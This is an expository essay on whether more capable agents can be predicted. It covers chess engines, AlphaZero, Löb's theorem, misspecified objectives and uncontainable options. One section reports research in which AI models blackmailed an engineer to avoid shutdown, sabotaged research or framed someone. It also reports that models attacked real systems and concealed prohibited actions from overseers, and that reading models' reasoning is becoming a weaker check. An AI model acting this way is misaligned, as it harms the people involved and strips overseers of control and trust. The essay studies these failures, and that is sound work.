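After all that work, this person could also play the move, so the copying argument still holds as long as both players have the same amount of time. The reader also wondered whether Deep Blue is more intelligent than people or merely faster. This distinction hardly matters for prediction, because a forecast that arrives thousands of years after the game is useless, and nobody knows a shortcut that would let a person finish in time.

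Anyone with a copy of the program can predict its moves by running it on the same position. Arbital allows for this by limiting the claim to people who predict "without machine aid". A person with a chess program on their phone can predict moves that no grandmaster would find, but they can also play those moves, so the person and the phone together are as strong as the program.

This proviso matters for engineers, who usually do have a copy of the system they want to predict. They can test the copy and watch what it does before they let the original act. The test is informative only if the copy faces the same situation as the original, which is easy to arrange with a chess position but much harder when a system has to deal with customers or with news that hasn't happened yet.

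### How often experts find the engine's move

Strong human players find many of the moves chosen by a chess engine, a program that plays chess. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, measures how often they do so in order to detect cheating. Tournament players are trying to find the best move rather than predict an engine, but looking for the best move is also about the best way to guess what an engine will choose. *Statistics and Analytics in Chess* gives these rates for players at different Elo ratings, where 2800 is roughly world championship level and 2000 is a strong amateur.

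| Player's rating | Moves that match the engine's first choice | Average loss per move, in pawns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2800 | 57.8% | 0.048 |
| 2600 | 54.8% | 0.063 |
| 2400 | 51.8% | 0.077 |
| 2200 | 48.8% | 0.091 |
| 2000 | 45.8% | 0.105 |

The players at the top of the table match the engine only 12 percentage points more often than those at the bottom, but the results of their games differ enormously. Elo ratings predict that a player rated *d* points below an opponent will score

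1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. For a gap of 800 points, that is about one point in a hundred games. A strong amateur who can guess nearly half the engine's moves would still lose almost every game against the world champion, because small differences accumulate. Over 40 moves, the average losses in the table add up to about two pawns at 2800 and about four at 2000.

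The world champion is in much the same position against an engine. *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds* (Regan, 2025) lists the engine Stockfish 16 with a rating of 3544. By the formula, a player rated 2800 should score about 1.4 points in a hundred games against it. The comparison is rough, because engines and people earn their ratings against different opponents and the figures in the table come from another engine. But a player as strong as the world champion would probably guess a little more than half of Stockfish's moves, and could be almost certain that Stockfish would win a match between them.

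However, matching an engine's moves isn't a reliable sign of success in a single tournament. Anatoly Karpov and Mikhail Tal tied for first place in Montreal in 1979, where Tal matched the engine's choice most often of all the players, at 61.6%, and Karpov least often, at 49.9%. About half of this difference came from the kinds of positions they played, according to Regan's model. Le Quang Liem matched the engine 69.1% of the time at a tournament in 2012 but scored only 3.5 points out of 9.

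Matching the engine's move is also weak evidence that someone has followed its reasoning if the move was obvious. In *Measuring Fidelity to a Computer Agent*, Regan explains that strong players are much more likely to find a move that the engine rates far above the alternatives.

Someone who can predict single moves fairly well is still very unlikely to predict a whole game. Suppose an expert guesses each of an engine's moves with 60% accuracy and sees the actual move after every guess. On average, the expert will make 1.5 correct guesses before the first mistake. The chance of guessing all of the engine's moves in a 40-move game is 0.6^40, or about one in 750 million.

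This calculation overstates the chance of predicting all 40 moves because it treats every move as equally hard. Suppose the expert predicts half the moves, which are nearly forced, with about 95% accuracy and the other half with about 25% accuracy. The average is still 60%, but the chance of predicting all 40 falls to about one in 3 trillion.

### Move 37 and AlphaZero's lessons

The best-known unpredicted move in the history of AI is AlphaGo's 37th in the second game against Lee Sedol. It was very strong, and it surprised both Lee and the commentators. Unlike MacIntyre's wheel, the move was easy to describe in advance, because a Go board has only 361 points and a stone can go on almost any empty one. But the commentators had no reason to expect it. An agent is even harder to predict if its observers can't imagine all its options, a condition that alignment writers call cognitive uncontainability.

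Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, asked whether people could learn to find such moves. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers searched its neural network for patterns of activity, which they called concepts, that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept a concept only if examples of it helped an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero choose better moves in new positions, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped about a quarter of the rest because those concepts fitted human games as well as they fitted AlphaZero's.

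Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. They found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and in 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, though one went only from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further up the board, where Black could chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so White could give up its queen several moves later and come out ahead. The same sacrifice would have lost without the advance. Each part of the plan was familiar to chess players, but the combination went against their usual principles.

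The first result, 25%, is less than half the rate at which top players match engines in ordinary games. This is unsurprising, because the researchers had looked for positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed. The improvement to 47% is encouraging, but Schut and colleagues call it only a proof of concept. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, and the lesson may simply have prompted the grandmasters to look for strange moves. No comparison group tried both sets without the lesson.

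If the grandmasters did learn something, their experience fits Vinge's Principle fairly well, because they became better at predicting AlphaZero's moves by learning to play those positions as it does. The gap between an observer and a more capable agent can therefore shrink, at least when the observer can learn the agent's ideas from examples.

Researchers might also try to predict a program by looking for familiar ideas inside it. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) examines a network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human ideas, such as control of the center, with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%. The deeper layers may contain ideas that people don't have, or human ideas in a form that the test missed. Either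 way, someone who searched only for familiar ideas would learn least about the layers closest to the network's decision.

### Yampolskiy's impossibility proof

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents the copying argument as a formal proof that nobody can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which it defines as a system smarter than any person. Yampolskiy reasons that a person who could accurately predict these decisions could also make them, and would therefore be equally smart, which contradicts the definition.

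The proof has the same gaps as the chess version, since it assumes that the person can carry out the decisions and has as much time as the machine. Even if we grant both assumptions, it shows only that nobody can predict *all* the decisions. A person could still be right about 99% of them, and Yampolskiy accepts that people may predict such a system better than chance.

The decisions that the person gets wrong can't all be trivial, because someone who copied a superintelligence with only trivial mistakes would do as well as it does. Together, the mistakes must account for the whole difference in ability. In chess, an expert who predicts the engine's forced recaptures but misses the quiet move that decides the game has missed the part that made the engine stronger.

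Yampolskiy also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that an observer's surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence. Regan's figures are roughly consistent with this, as the match rate falls by 1.5 percentage points for every 100 points of rating. At that rate, an 800-point gap would lower the match rate by only 12 percentage points, so even a large difference in ability would leave many actions predictable. But these figures come from a board game with fixed rules, and predictability could fall much more where an agent can do things that its observers haven't thought of.

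The paper reviews several ways of predicting a system without knowing its individual actions. For example, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld found that some processes become predictable when described more coarsely, even though there is no known shortcut for predicting them in detail. Michael Nielsen, another physicist, argued that the laws of physics let people rule out some futures even after machines have far surpassed humans.

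Yampolskiy thinks people can make AI safer, but he concludes that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". The proof doesn't establish this conclusion. Programmers can make sure that a chess engine plays only legal moves, even if they don't know which one it will choose. The copying argument doesn't show whether they can give comparable assurances about a system that acts in the world.

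### What the forecast of the result depends on

In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the makers of an AI system have to predict whether its actions will lead to acceptable results, and they doubt that anyone can do this for a highly intelligent system. They agree that nobody needs to foresee every action. An optimist might give the example of AlphaGo, whose next move people don't need to predict as long as they know that it will win.

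Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mainly argue that an intelligent agent has to weigh the reasons for and against an action before it can know what it will decide. If a simple method could predict whether the agent's decisions would be harmful, the agent could use that method to learn the result without weighing the reasons. They think this is impossible, so they conclude that no such method can exist.

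Chess engines are a counterexample to the broad version of this claim. Stockfish has to examine millions of positions to choose a move, but we can use the one-line Elo formula to predict that it will beat a club player. If Stockfish's programmers added the formula to the program, it could forecast its own victory before considering any moves, though it would still have to examine the positions to win. The forecast is slightly less certain than Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum require, but it shows that a simple method can predict the result of complicated deliberation very well.

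The formula works only because everyone knows that Stockfish is trying to win. If somebody secretly reversed its evaluation of positions, so that it looked for the fastest way to lose, it would still search as deeply, and its rating and record would stay the same until the next game. A spectator who relied on them would be about 99% sure that it would beat the club player, and would be wrong.

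## What an agent's aims reveal about what it will bring about

The spectator who bet on the altered Stockfish was right about its strength but wrong about its aim. Anyone who forecasts a result without forecasting the actions has to know both the agent's strength and its aim. Aims are often hard to find out, and even an observer who knows the aim can predict only part of the result.

### What a known aim predicts

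Suppose an agent ranks the states of the world by a score U(s) and is capable enough to reach a state that scores at least u. An observer who knows U can then predict that the final state will have U(s) ≥ u. A more capable agent can reach a higher u, and fewer states score that high, so the prediction is narrower.

The parish council from the wage model wants to keep wages up. With land fixed and α at one half, wages rise in proportion to A/√L. An observer who trusts the council to raise wages by 41% can infer that A²/L will roughly double. Half the workers leaving would have that effect, as would a 41% rise in productivity or many combinations of the two. The observer can rule out a parish with twice as many workers and the old techniques, but can't tell whether half the present workers will have left.

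An observer can sometimes predict an agent's intermediate steps without knowing its final aim. Alignment writers imagine people finding a huge alien machine that contains superconducting cables. The finders could guess that the cables carry energy efficiently, even without knowing the machine's purpose. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, take from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro the general principle that an agent can meet nearly any goal better with more resources. This is usually called instrumental convergence, because agents with different aims converge on the same means, such as energy, materials and information.

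The forecast works by averaging over possible aims. Suppose settlers land on an island, and an observer doesn't know whether they plan to build a church, a ship or a bridge. The chance that they will cut timber is

P(timber) = Σ P(aim) × P(timber, given that aim).

If each of the three aims would lead them to cut timber 95% of the time, the probability that they will cut timber is 95%, whatever odds the observer puts on each aim. Crookes's forecast about nitrogen worked for a similar reason, since several different discoveries would have had the same effect.

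But these forecasts take existing techniques for granted, and an inventive agent can change which means are useful. In 1898 it was reasonable to expect anyone who wanted more wheat to want nitrate from Chile. After Haber found a way to make ammonia using nitrogen from the air, farmers needed nitrogen as much as before but no longer had to get it from Chile. The abstract forecast that they would want nitrogen therefore stayed correct for longer than the more specific forecast that they would want Chilean nitrate.

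Soares and Fallenstein go further and argue that superintelligent agents would by default have incentives to take resources that people are using, and to resist attempts to change them. This doesn't mean they will do so, because the drawbacks can outweigh an incentive, and extra resources do very little to further some aims, such as a thermostat's. The principle also concerns nearly all *possible* goals, whereas engineers don't pick goals at random. It gives a good reason to check whether a particular system's aims are among the exceptions, but it can't show whether they are.

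### What a known aim leaves open

An observer who knows that Deep Blue will win still can't tell which of its pieces will survive, because its aim doesn't include keeping any particular piece. The observer can guess that it will try to keep its queen, since a queen helps it win, but it will give the queen up if that wins faster.

Engineers have had the same experience with physical devices. Soares and Fallenstein describe a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program's circuit used the tracks on its circuit board as a makeshift radio to amplify signals from nearby computers. The circuit did oscillate, so it was in the preferred set. Presumably the engineers also wanted it to work without computers nearby, but the score didn't measure that.

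*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens to attributes of the world that an agent's objective leaves out. In the model, a person values L attributes and always prefers more of each. Only some combinations are physically possible, and increasing any one attribute always uses up some of what the others need. The agent receives an objective that covers fewer than L of these attributes and eventually maximizes it.

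Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible value. If such an attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, so the state would not be final.

A case with two attributes shows how this affects the person. Suppose a village values its harvest h and the cleanliness of its river r equally, so its utility is h + r. The possible combinations are those with

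2^h + 2^r ≤ 1024.

The village tells an agent to maximize the harvest and doesn't mention the river. The agent starts at a harvest of 6 and moves along the limit.

| Harvest | River | Village's utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 9.9 | 15.9 |
| 9 | 9 | 18 |
| 9.9 | 6.1 | 16.0 |
| 9.99 | 2.8 | 12.8 |
| 9.999 | −0.5 | 9.5 |

The village gains at first. After the second row, the harvest can only approach 10, and the river loses about 3.3 points each time the agent closes nine tenths of the remaining gap. If the river can keep getting worse, the village's utility will fall without limit.

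Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the conditions for this. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The second condition matters because if the river in the example could never fall below 8, the agent would stop at a harvest of about 9.6, and the village's utility would be 17.6, higher than at the start.

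The assumption that attributes always compete is also a strong one. Healthy soil raises the harvest, so an agent that planned far enough ahead would look after the soil even if nobody mentioned it, much as Deep Blue protects its queen. The theorem therefore supports the forecast that an omitted feature will get worse if preserving it uses resources and doesn't help the agent achieve its aim. If preserving a feature neither helps nor uses resources, we can't predict from the aim what will happen to it.

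The paper also discusses two remedies. The village could require the agent to leave the river as it is, so that any gain in the harvest would be a real gain. In the example, though, the harvest could not grow under this rule, because the village starts at the limit of what is possible. Alternatively, the village could keep revising the objective. At the start, giving up a little river cleanliness yields 15 times as much harvest, so the village should ask for harvest. When both reach 9, giving up a little cleanliness yields only an equal amount of harvest, and the village should switch the agent off. This works if the agent changes things slowly compared with how often people check, and if it doesn't waste resources. If it might waste resources, the only instruction with a guaranteed outcome is to switch it off immediately.

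Both remedies require somebody to know that the river matters and keep track of it. They help much less with an effect that nobody has thought to measure.

### Why behavior alone does not reveal an aim

We know Deep Blue's aim because its programmers chose it, but we have to infer people's aims from what they do and say. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that we can't determine those aims from behavior without further assumptions.

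One way to model a person uses a reward function R, which records what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behavior, with all the person's biases and mistakes. If π is the person's behavior in every situation, then p(R) = π. An observer who sees only π has to find both p and R. But every R is compatible with π, because there is always a planner that ignores R and produces π regardless.

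When several explanations fit the same facts, scientists normally prefer the simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't help here. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behavior, and some absurd ones contain almost nothing else. A sensible explanation has to contain more, such as how strongly an irrelevant number sways the price someone will pay, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

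If a reward function R and a planner p fit an agent's behavior, so do a reward function with every value of R reversed and a planner that pursues the reverse of whatever reward function it is given. Even when the first explanation is sensible, this opposite one is about as simple, because describing it takes only two extra minus signs.

The argument about simplicity depends on the programming language. Somebody could invent a language that gives the sensible explanation a very short name and the others long names, but they would first need to know which explanation was sensible.

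This ambiguity matters little for some forecasts about a strong chess player but a lot for others. The table lists four explanations that fit all the player's games equally well.

| What the player wants | How the player chooses | What a perfect planner with the same wants would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To win | Usually picks good moves for that aim | Win more often |
| To lose | Usually picks bad moves for that aim | Lose as fast as possible |
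| To make exactly these moves | Picks the wanted move | Play exactly as before |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed habit | Anything |

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Such an observer can predict the player perfectly without knowing which row is right. The rows lead to different forecasts only when the planning changes, as when an engineer builds a stronger version of a program, or an assistant that pursues somebody's aims more effectively than they can. Vingean uncertainty concerns such cases.

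In practice nobody takes the second row seriously. People assume that chess players generally choose moves that suit their aims, and most make similar assumptions about one another. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Their argument shows that the observer has to supply them, because they can't be inferred from behavior alone. It doesn't imply that the assumptions are wrong.

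The theorem also leaves open whether an observer could learn more about an agent's aims by looking inside it. This would have worked with Deep Blue, because the program contained an explicit rule for scoring positions. The makers of a large language model can inspect every number in its network, but nobody wrote an aim into those numbers. Engineers train the network on examples and rewards, then test what it does.

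### How far trained aims carry over

In 2025 Anthropic published tests that placed AI models in fictional dilemmas. Some models took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested which kinds of training would stop this. Most of the experiments summarized below used Claude Sonnet 4, which took the harmful option 22% of the time on average across tests of whether it would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The researchers measured the training text in tokens (words or parts of words).

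| Added training | Amount of text | Harmful choices on the tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in dilemmas like those in the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, and the AI also reasons about its ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises people who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

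In the second row, the rate fell by less than a third, which is surprising because every example showed the right behavior in a situation very similar to the test. Examples that included reasons worked far better. The advice conversations, in which the AI faced no dilemma itself and took no action, worked as well as 28 times as much text that closely resembled the test. The quality of the answers mattered too. When Kutasov and colleagues left out a step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate was 19%.

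The models in the last two rows scored nearly the same, but the one trained on advice did better on a broader audit than the one trained on imitations of the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training also included such imitations, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. This is a practical version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because a low score on the test could come from a model that has acquired the intended aim or from one that has only learned how to behave in this sort of story.

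Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI character in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that in situations that safety training barely covers, a model falls back on what it learned about AI behavior from its original training text, much of it from science fiction. One experiment supports this explanation. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs, together with documents about Claude's intended character, cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

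Other evidence is encouraging for failures that researchers have already identified. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten such failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced the failures on a test the agents had not trained against, in longer audit conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods that 28 experienced researchers each spent up to eight hours devising. But somebody had to describe each failure and build a way to measure it before the agents could start.

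Reports from models in use are less reassuring. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, reports that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions that their instructions prohibited. The newest models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading that reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to find out what a model is trying to do.

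In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) thinks that most current language models are "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. Those views are compatible. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent test scenarios, we can be about 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than 0.3% of scenarios of the same kind. That helps predict its behavior in ordinary work, but the calculation doesn't apply to kinds of scenarios that the testers didn't include. Claude Opus 4.5 never took the harmful option in these tests, but Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out that it would do so elsewhere.

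### Approving a successor without predicting it

The same problem arises when an agent builds a more capable successor or rewrites its own program. According to Arbital, Vinge's Principle implies that the builder has to approve the design without knowing the successor's exact observations, internal state or actions. Soares and Fallenstein call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection.

The builder can instead try to prove that, for every action *a*, the successor will do *a* only if *a* is safe. This proof doesn't require the builder to know which actions the successor will take. Soares and Fallenstein think that existing methods could verify that a military drone obeys certain rules of engagement. They expect verifying an AI general that runs a whole war and can think of new strategies to be a very different problem.

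The researchers concentrate on proofs because a mistake could do great harm, and because engineers use formal logic when they need extreme reliability, as with autopilots. A human supervisor might reasonably accept much weaker evidence than a proof. But agents that rely on proof have trouble trusting successors that reason exactly as they do.

### Löb's theorem

The trouble comes from a result that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a consistent set of axioms that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let □P stand for "T proves P". Löb's theorem is:

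If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

By Löb's theorem, T can prove □P → P, which means "if P has a proof in T, then P is true", only when T already proves P. Gödel's theorem about consistency is the special case where P is "0 = 1". Then □P → P means that T is consistent, so T can prove its own consistency only if it also proves that 0 = 1.

The proof uses a self-referential sentence L, which Gödel's methods let us write in the language of arithmetic. Suppose T proves □P → P.

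1. Choose L so that T proves that L is equivalent to □L → P.
2. If T proves L, it also proves □L → P, by the equivalence. It can also check its own proof of L, so it proves □L. Together these give P. This reasoning can itself be carried out in T, so T proves □L → □P.
3. Combining this with the supposition, T proves □L → P.
4. That is equivalent to L, so T proves L, and therefore also □L.
5. From steps 3 and 4, T proves P.

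Now suppose an agent controls the floodgates above a village and wants to hand over to a faster successor. Both reason from T. The successor will take an action only after proving from T that the action is safe, meaning that the village will stay dry. By reading the successor's program, the first agent can prove:

For every action *a*, if the successor takes *a*, then □(*a* is safe).

To approve the successor, the first agent needs to get from □(*a* is safe) to the conclusion that *a* is safe. By Löb's theorem, T proves □(*a* is safe) → *a* is safe only for actions it already proves safe. If the first agent added a rule to T that allowed this step for every action, Löb's theorem would apply to the enlarged system too, and the agent could prove that flooding the village was safe. It could check each action separately, but then it would have to do all the successor's thinking itself. Researchers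 call this problem the Löbian obstacle.

One way around this problem is to give the successor weaker axioms. If the first agent reasons from T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true, it can approve a successor that reasons from T alone. But that successor would have to give its own successor axioms weaker than T, and so on. An agent that starts with a hundred layers of such assumptions can use this method for only a hundred generations.

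Agents can also avoid the obstacle by trusting their future selves without proof, but they can then fall into the procrastination paradox. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes how such an agent puts off a task forever because it can always do it later. Suppose the floodgate agent must open a certain gate once, on any day it chooses. Each morning it decides to wait because it expects tomorrow's agent to open the gate, so the gate never opens.

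### What later work on successors has achieved

Researchers have looked for forms of trust strong enough to let an agent build successors that share its standards but weak enough to avoid the paradoxes. They call agents that can build such successors over many generations tiling agents, because each repeats the pattern of the one before. The results in *Embedded Agency* apply only to limited kinds of agent, such as satisficers, which accept any outcome above a set threshold. Satisficers are easier to handle because the builder only has to show that each action the successor might take clears the threshold, without comparing it with the alternatives.

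Replacing certainty with probability doesn't automatically remove the difficulty. Soares and Fallenstein report that many of the same obstacles carried over to early probabilistic logics. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) found that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which most models of agents in game theory and computer science rely on, become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences. It offers two new logics that avoid this.

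Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, made more progress on an agent's trust in its own later beliefs. It is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them, and for improving those probabilities over time. In the long run, it trusts its later probabilities, roughly in the sense that its present probability for a statement is close to 90% or higher on the assumption that its later probability will be above 90%. This doesn't require working out in advance what the later probability will be or how the method will reach it.

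That is close to what Vingean reflection requires, and it avoids Löb's theorem because the trust is only approximate. But the guarantee holds in the limit, with no useful bound on how long it takes, and the method is far too slow for practical use. The guarantee also concerns beliefs, whereas an agent that builds a successor has to trust the successor's choices.

More recent work mostly accepts that full certainty is unattainable. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) holds that the Löbian obstacle makes it impossible to certify a successor completely, and that probabilistic methods only partly overcome it. The paper instead accepts approximate trust over a limited period. That would be enough for many purposes, as long as somebody rechecks the system before the period ends.

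Even a complete solution would only show that the successor keeps the aim it inherits. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) includes a result in which a self-improving system never changes its goals, yet its true score falls because the measure it improves differs from the real objective. The village's harvest agent could pass its objective unchanged through a hundred successors, and each would be better than the last at sacrificing the river for a larger harvest.

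## Whether the conditions an inventor may create can be listed in advance

The village in the harvest example lost its clean river because nobody had put the river into the agent's objective. If the villagers had had a complete list of the conditions the agent might create, they could have marked the ones they wouldn't accept and avoided this loss. Someone could quickly write most of that list for an agent that can only open and close a floodgate. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists disagree about whether anyone could write a complete list for an agent that invents things.

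### Options an observer cannot imagine

Alignment writers call an agent cognitively uncontainable when an observer can't effectively imagine or search all the strategies open to it. Deep Blue was uncontainable for the club player because it played better than she did. But Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* says an agent doesn't have to be more capable than its observer to be uncontainable. A fairly weak program may search among options that people find hard to think about, and come up with strategies that are poor but unexpected.

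Noughts and crosses has few enough positions to list in advance. Each of the nine squares is empty or holds one of two marks, so there are at most 3^9, or 19,683, arrangements of the board. This list covers everything that can decide the game only if the program can do nothing except place marks. In Arbital's example, a program gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent, which the list doesn't cover. Any such list therefore depends on conditions that restrict the agent to the listed moves.

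An agent is *strongly* uncontainable when it uses facts the observer doesn't know, so that the observer wouldn't recognize its solution even after seeing it. Arbital's example is people in the eleventh century who want to cool a house. They could understand a plan to run cold river water over nearby surfaces. But a sketch of an air conditioner, with no explanation or demonstration, would not look to them like a way to cool anything, whereas anyone who understood a description of MacIntyre's wheel could build one.

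They would already have known part of the answer, because people had long cooled water by letting some of it evaporate through the walls of porous jars. They didn't know that a machine can compress the vapor until it turns back into liquid, release the heat outdoors and use the same fluid again. So strong uncontainability comes from not knowing particular facts, and teaching people those facts could remove it. Switching the machine on would also show them that it worked, but an observer worried about harmful results would want to know beforehand.

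Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* adds that an observer who lacks such facts may be unable to set a low upper limit on what the agent can achieve. People in the tenth century who tried to predict the limits of twentieth-century technology would have set many of them too low. They would have been right about a few, for example that nobody would raise the dead, but they couldn't have known which ones.

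### Swim bladders and engine blocks

Some biologists think that evolution produces conditions nobody could have listed. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, contrast evolution with physics, where physicists can describe all of a system's possible states, called its phase space, before anything happens. *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013) gives the example of seven billiard balls on a table, where every state is a set of positions and speeds and no collision adds a new kind of quantity. Longo and colleagues argue that the quantities that matter in biology are functions, such as hearing, and that new ones keep appearing.

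Their main example is the swim bladder, an organ that lets a fish stay at one depth. It developed from the lungs of early fish. Water got into some of these lungs, and a sac that held both air and water could then evolve to adjust buoyancy. Once fish had swim bladders, a worm or a bacterium could evolve to live only inside them. The new organ had created a habitat that a description of fish with only lungs would not have included.

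Longo and colleagues challenge the reader to name every feature of the human body that might take on a new function in the next three million years. Doing so would require naming every environment in which people might live, and nobody would know when the list was finished. They conclude that the possible uses of a part are indefinite in number and have no natural order, so no algorithm can list them.

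Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) extend the argument to everyday objects in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*. People use a screwdriver to tighten screws, but also to open paint cans, wedge doors and scrape putty off windows. An engine block can serve as a tractor chassis, a paperweight or a wine rack, with the bottles in its cylinders, and its corners can crack a coconut. Nobody can deduce that it cracks coconuts from its use as a paperweight, because a paperweight only has to be heavy, while cracking a coconut takes something hard and sharp. Roli and colleagues claim only that nobody can list all the uses beforehand, not that the uses are infinite. They compare a computer program to a box of LEGO bricks, which fit together in an enormous number of ways that all follow from the shapes of the bricks. Someone who also has sticky tape and a cutter can make pieces of any shape, so nobody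 can work out from the original list of parts what they will build.

These examples show that people cannot write the list, but not that no algorithm could. A computer could, in principle, print every possible text of up to 500 characters in alphabetical order. With an alphabet of 30 characters, there are about 10^739 of them. The printout would include clear descriptions of cracking a coconut on an engine block, of the swim bladder, and of every other use that can be described in 500 characters. Nearly all the rest would be gibberish, and much of what wasn't gibberish would be false. So an algorithm can list the uses, but this one doesn't separate them from the other texts.

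Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The World Is Not a Theorem*, go further and claim that set theory does not apply to the uses of objects at all. But the sentences in the printout form an ordinary set, which includes a sentence for each use. Kauffman and Roli could reply that a sentence describes a use only to a reader who sees the point of it. That is true, and the reader of the printout is then in the same position as the people with the sketch of the air conditioner.

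Roli and colleagues also conclude that algorithms cannot discover new uses, and that current kinds of program therefore cannot achieve artificial general intelligence. Later work has undermined this conclusion. For example, OpenAI's model settled the exponent of matrix multiplication using sphere tensors that nobody had supplied. Roli and colleagues anticipated that machines would surprise people, but argued that a surprising output still follows from the program and its data, so it isn't truly new. By that standard, nothing a computer did could count as new, which makes the claim true by definition. The distinction also doesn't matter to someone compiling a list of uses, because the list is incomplete whether an organism or an algorithm finds the missing use.

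### Exceptions to a rule

Each new use of an object may also be an exception to an old rule about it, and philosophers of science have argued for decades about whether anyone can list the exceptions. Lange (1993), in *Natural Laws and the Problem of Provisos*, takes the law that a heated metal bar expands by

ΔL = k L₀ ΔT

where L₀ is the bar's length, ΔT is the rise in temperature and k depends on the metal. A one-meter aluminum bar heated by 50°C should grow by a little over a millimeter. It won't if somebody is hammering one end inward. We could add "unless somebody is hammering it", but then we would also have to mention bars encased on four sides in something rigid. And gentle hammering that only slides the bar along a smooth surface is not an exception after all. Without the exceptions, the law is false. With the clause "unless something interferes", it seems to tell us only that the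 bar will expand by this amount except when it doesn't.

The philosopher Carl Hempel called such unstated assumptions provisos. *Provisoes* (Hempel 1988) gives the example of a bar magnet broken in two, with the halves hung close together on long threads. The halves should swing into a straight line, but a draft or another strong magnet could prevent this, and the pieces may no longer be magnets if the bar was broken at a high temperature. Hempel described a proviso as an assumption of completeness, meaning that nothing else present affects the result. The theory of magnetism doesn't cover drafts, so it can't guarantee that this assumption holds or give the odds that a draft will spoil the experiment.

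Lange and others read Hempel as showing that the provisos are too many to state. Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, reply that Hempel's own examples show the opposite for fundamental physics. If two stars orbit each other, an astronomer can exclude every outside influence in one sentence: the total force on each star equals the gravitational pull of the other. This rules out electricity, friction and even the "angelic, or diabolic influences" that Hempel mentioned, because "total force" in Newton's theory covers anything able to change a body's motion.

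Economists have no such term. The rule that prices rise when demand rises and supply stays the same can fail after a natural disaster, when sellers don't know about the demand, or when many people behave irrationally. Earman and Roberts see little hope of completing this list in the vocabulary of economics, since much of what can disturb a market is not economic. *Hempel's Provisos and Ceteris Paribus Clauses* (2011) disputes their sharp separation between Hempel's problem and the problem of vague exceptions, and treats the two as a single cluster. Either way, Earman and Roberts seem right that the length of a list of exceptions depends on the words available.

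A short proviso may still be hard to check. To find out whether gravity is the only force on a star, an astronomer has to look for others, and Hempel observed that in ordinary periods scientists look only for the kinds included in their theories. Laboratories don't shield their equipment against telekinesis, for example. This policy is sensible, but it occasionally misses a real influence. In 1896 the physicist Henri Becquerel found that a wrapped photographic plate had darkened inside a closed drawer, where he had stored it with uranium salts. The salts had emitted a kind of radiation that nobody had known to exclude.

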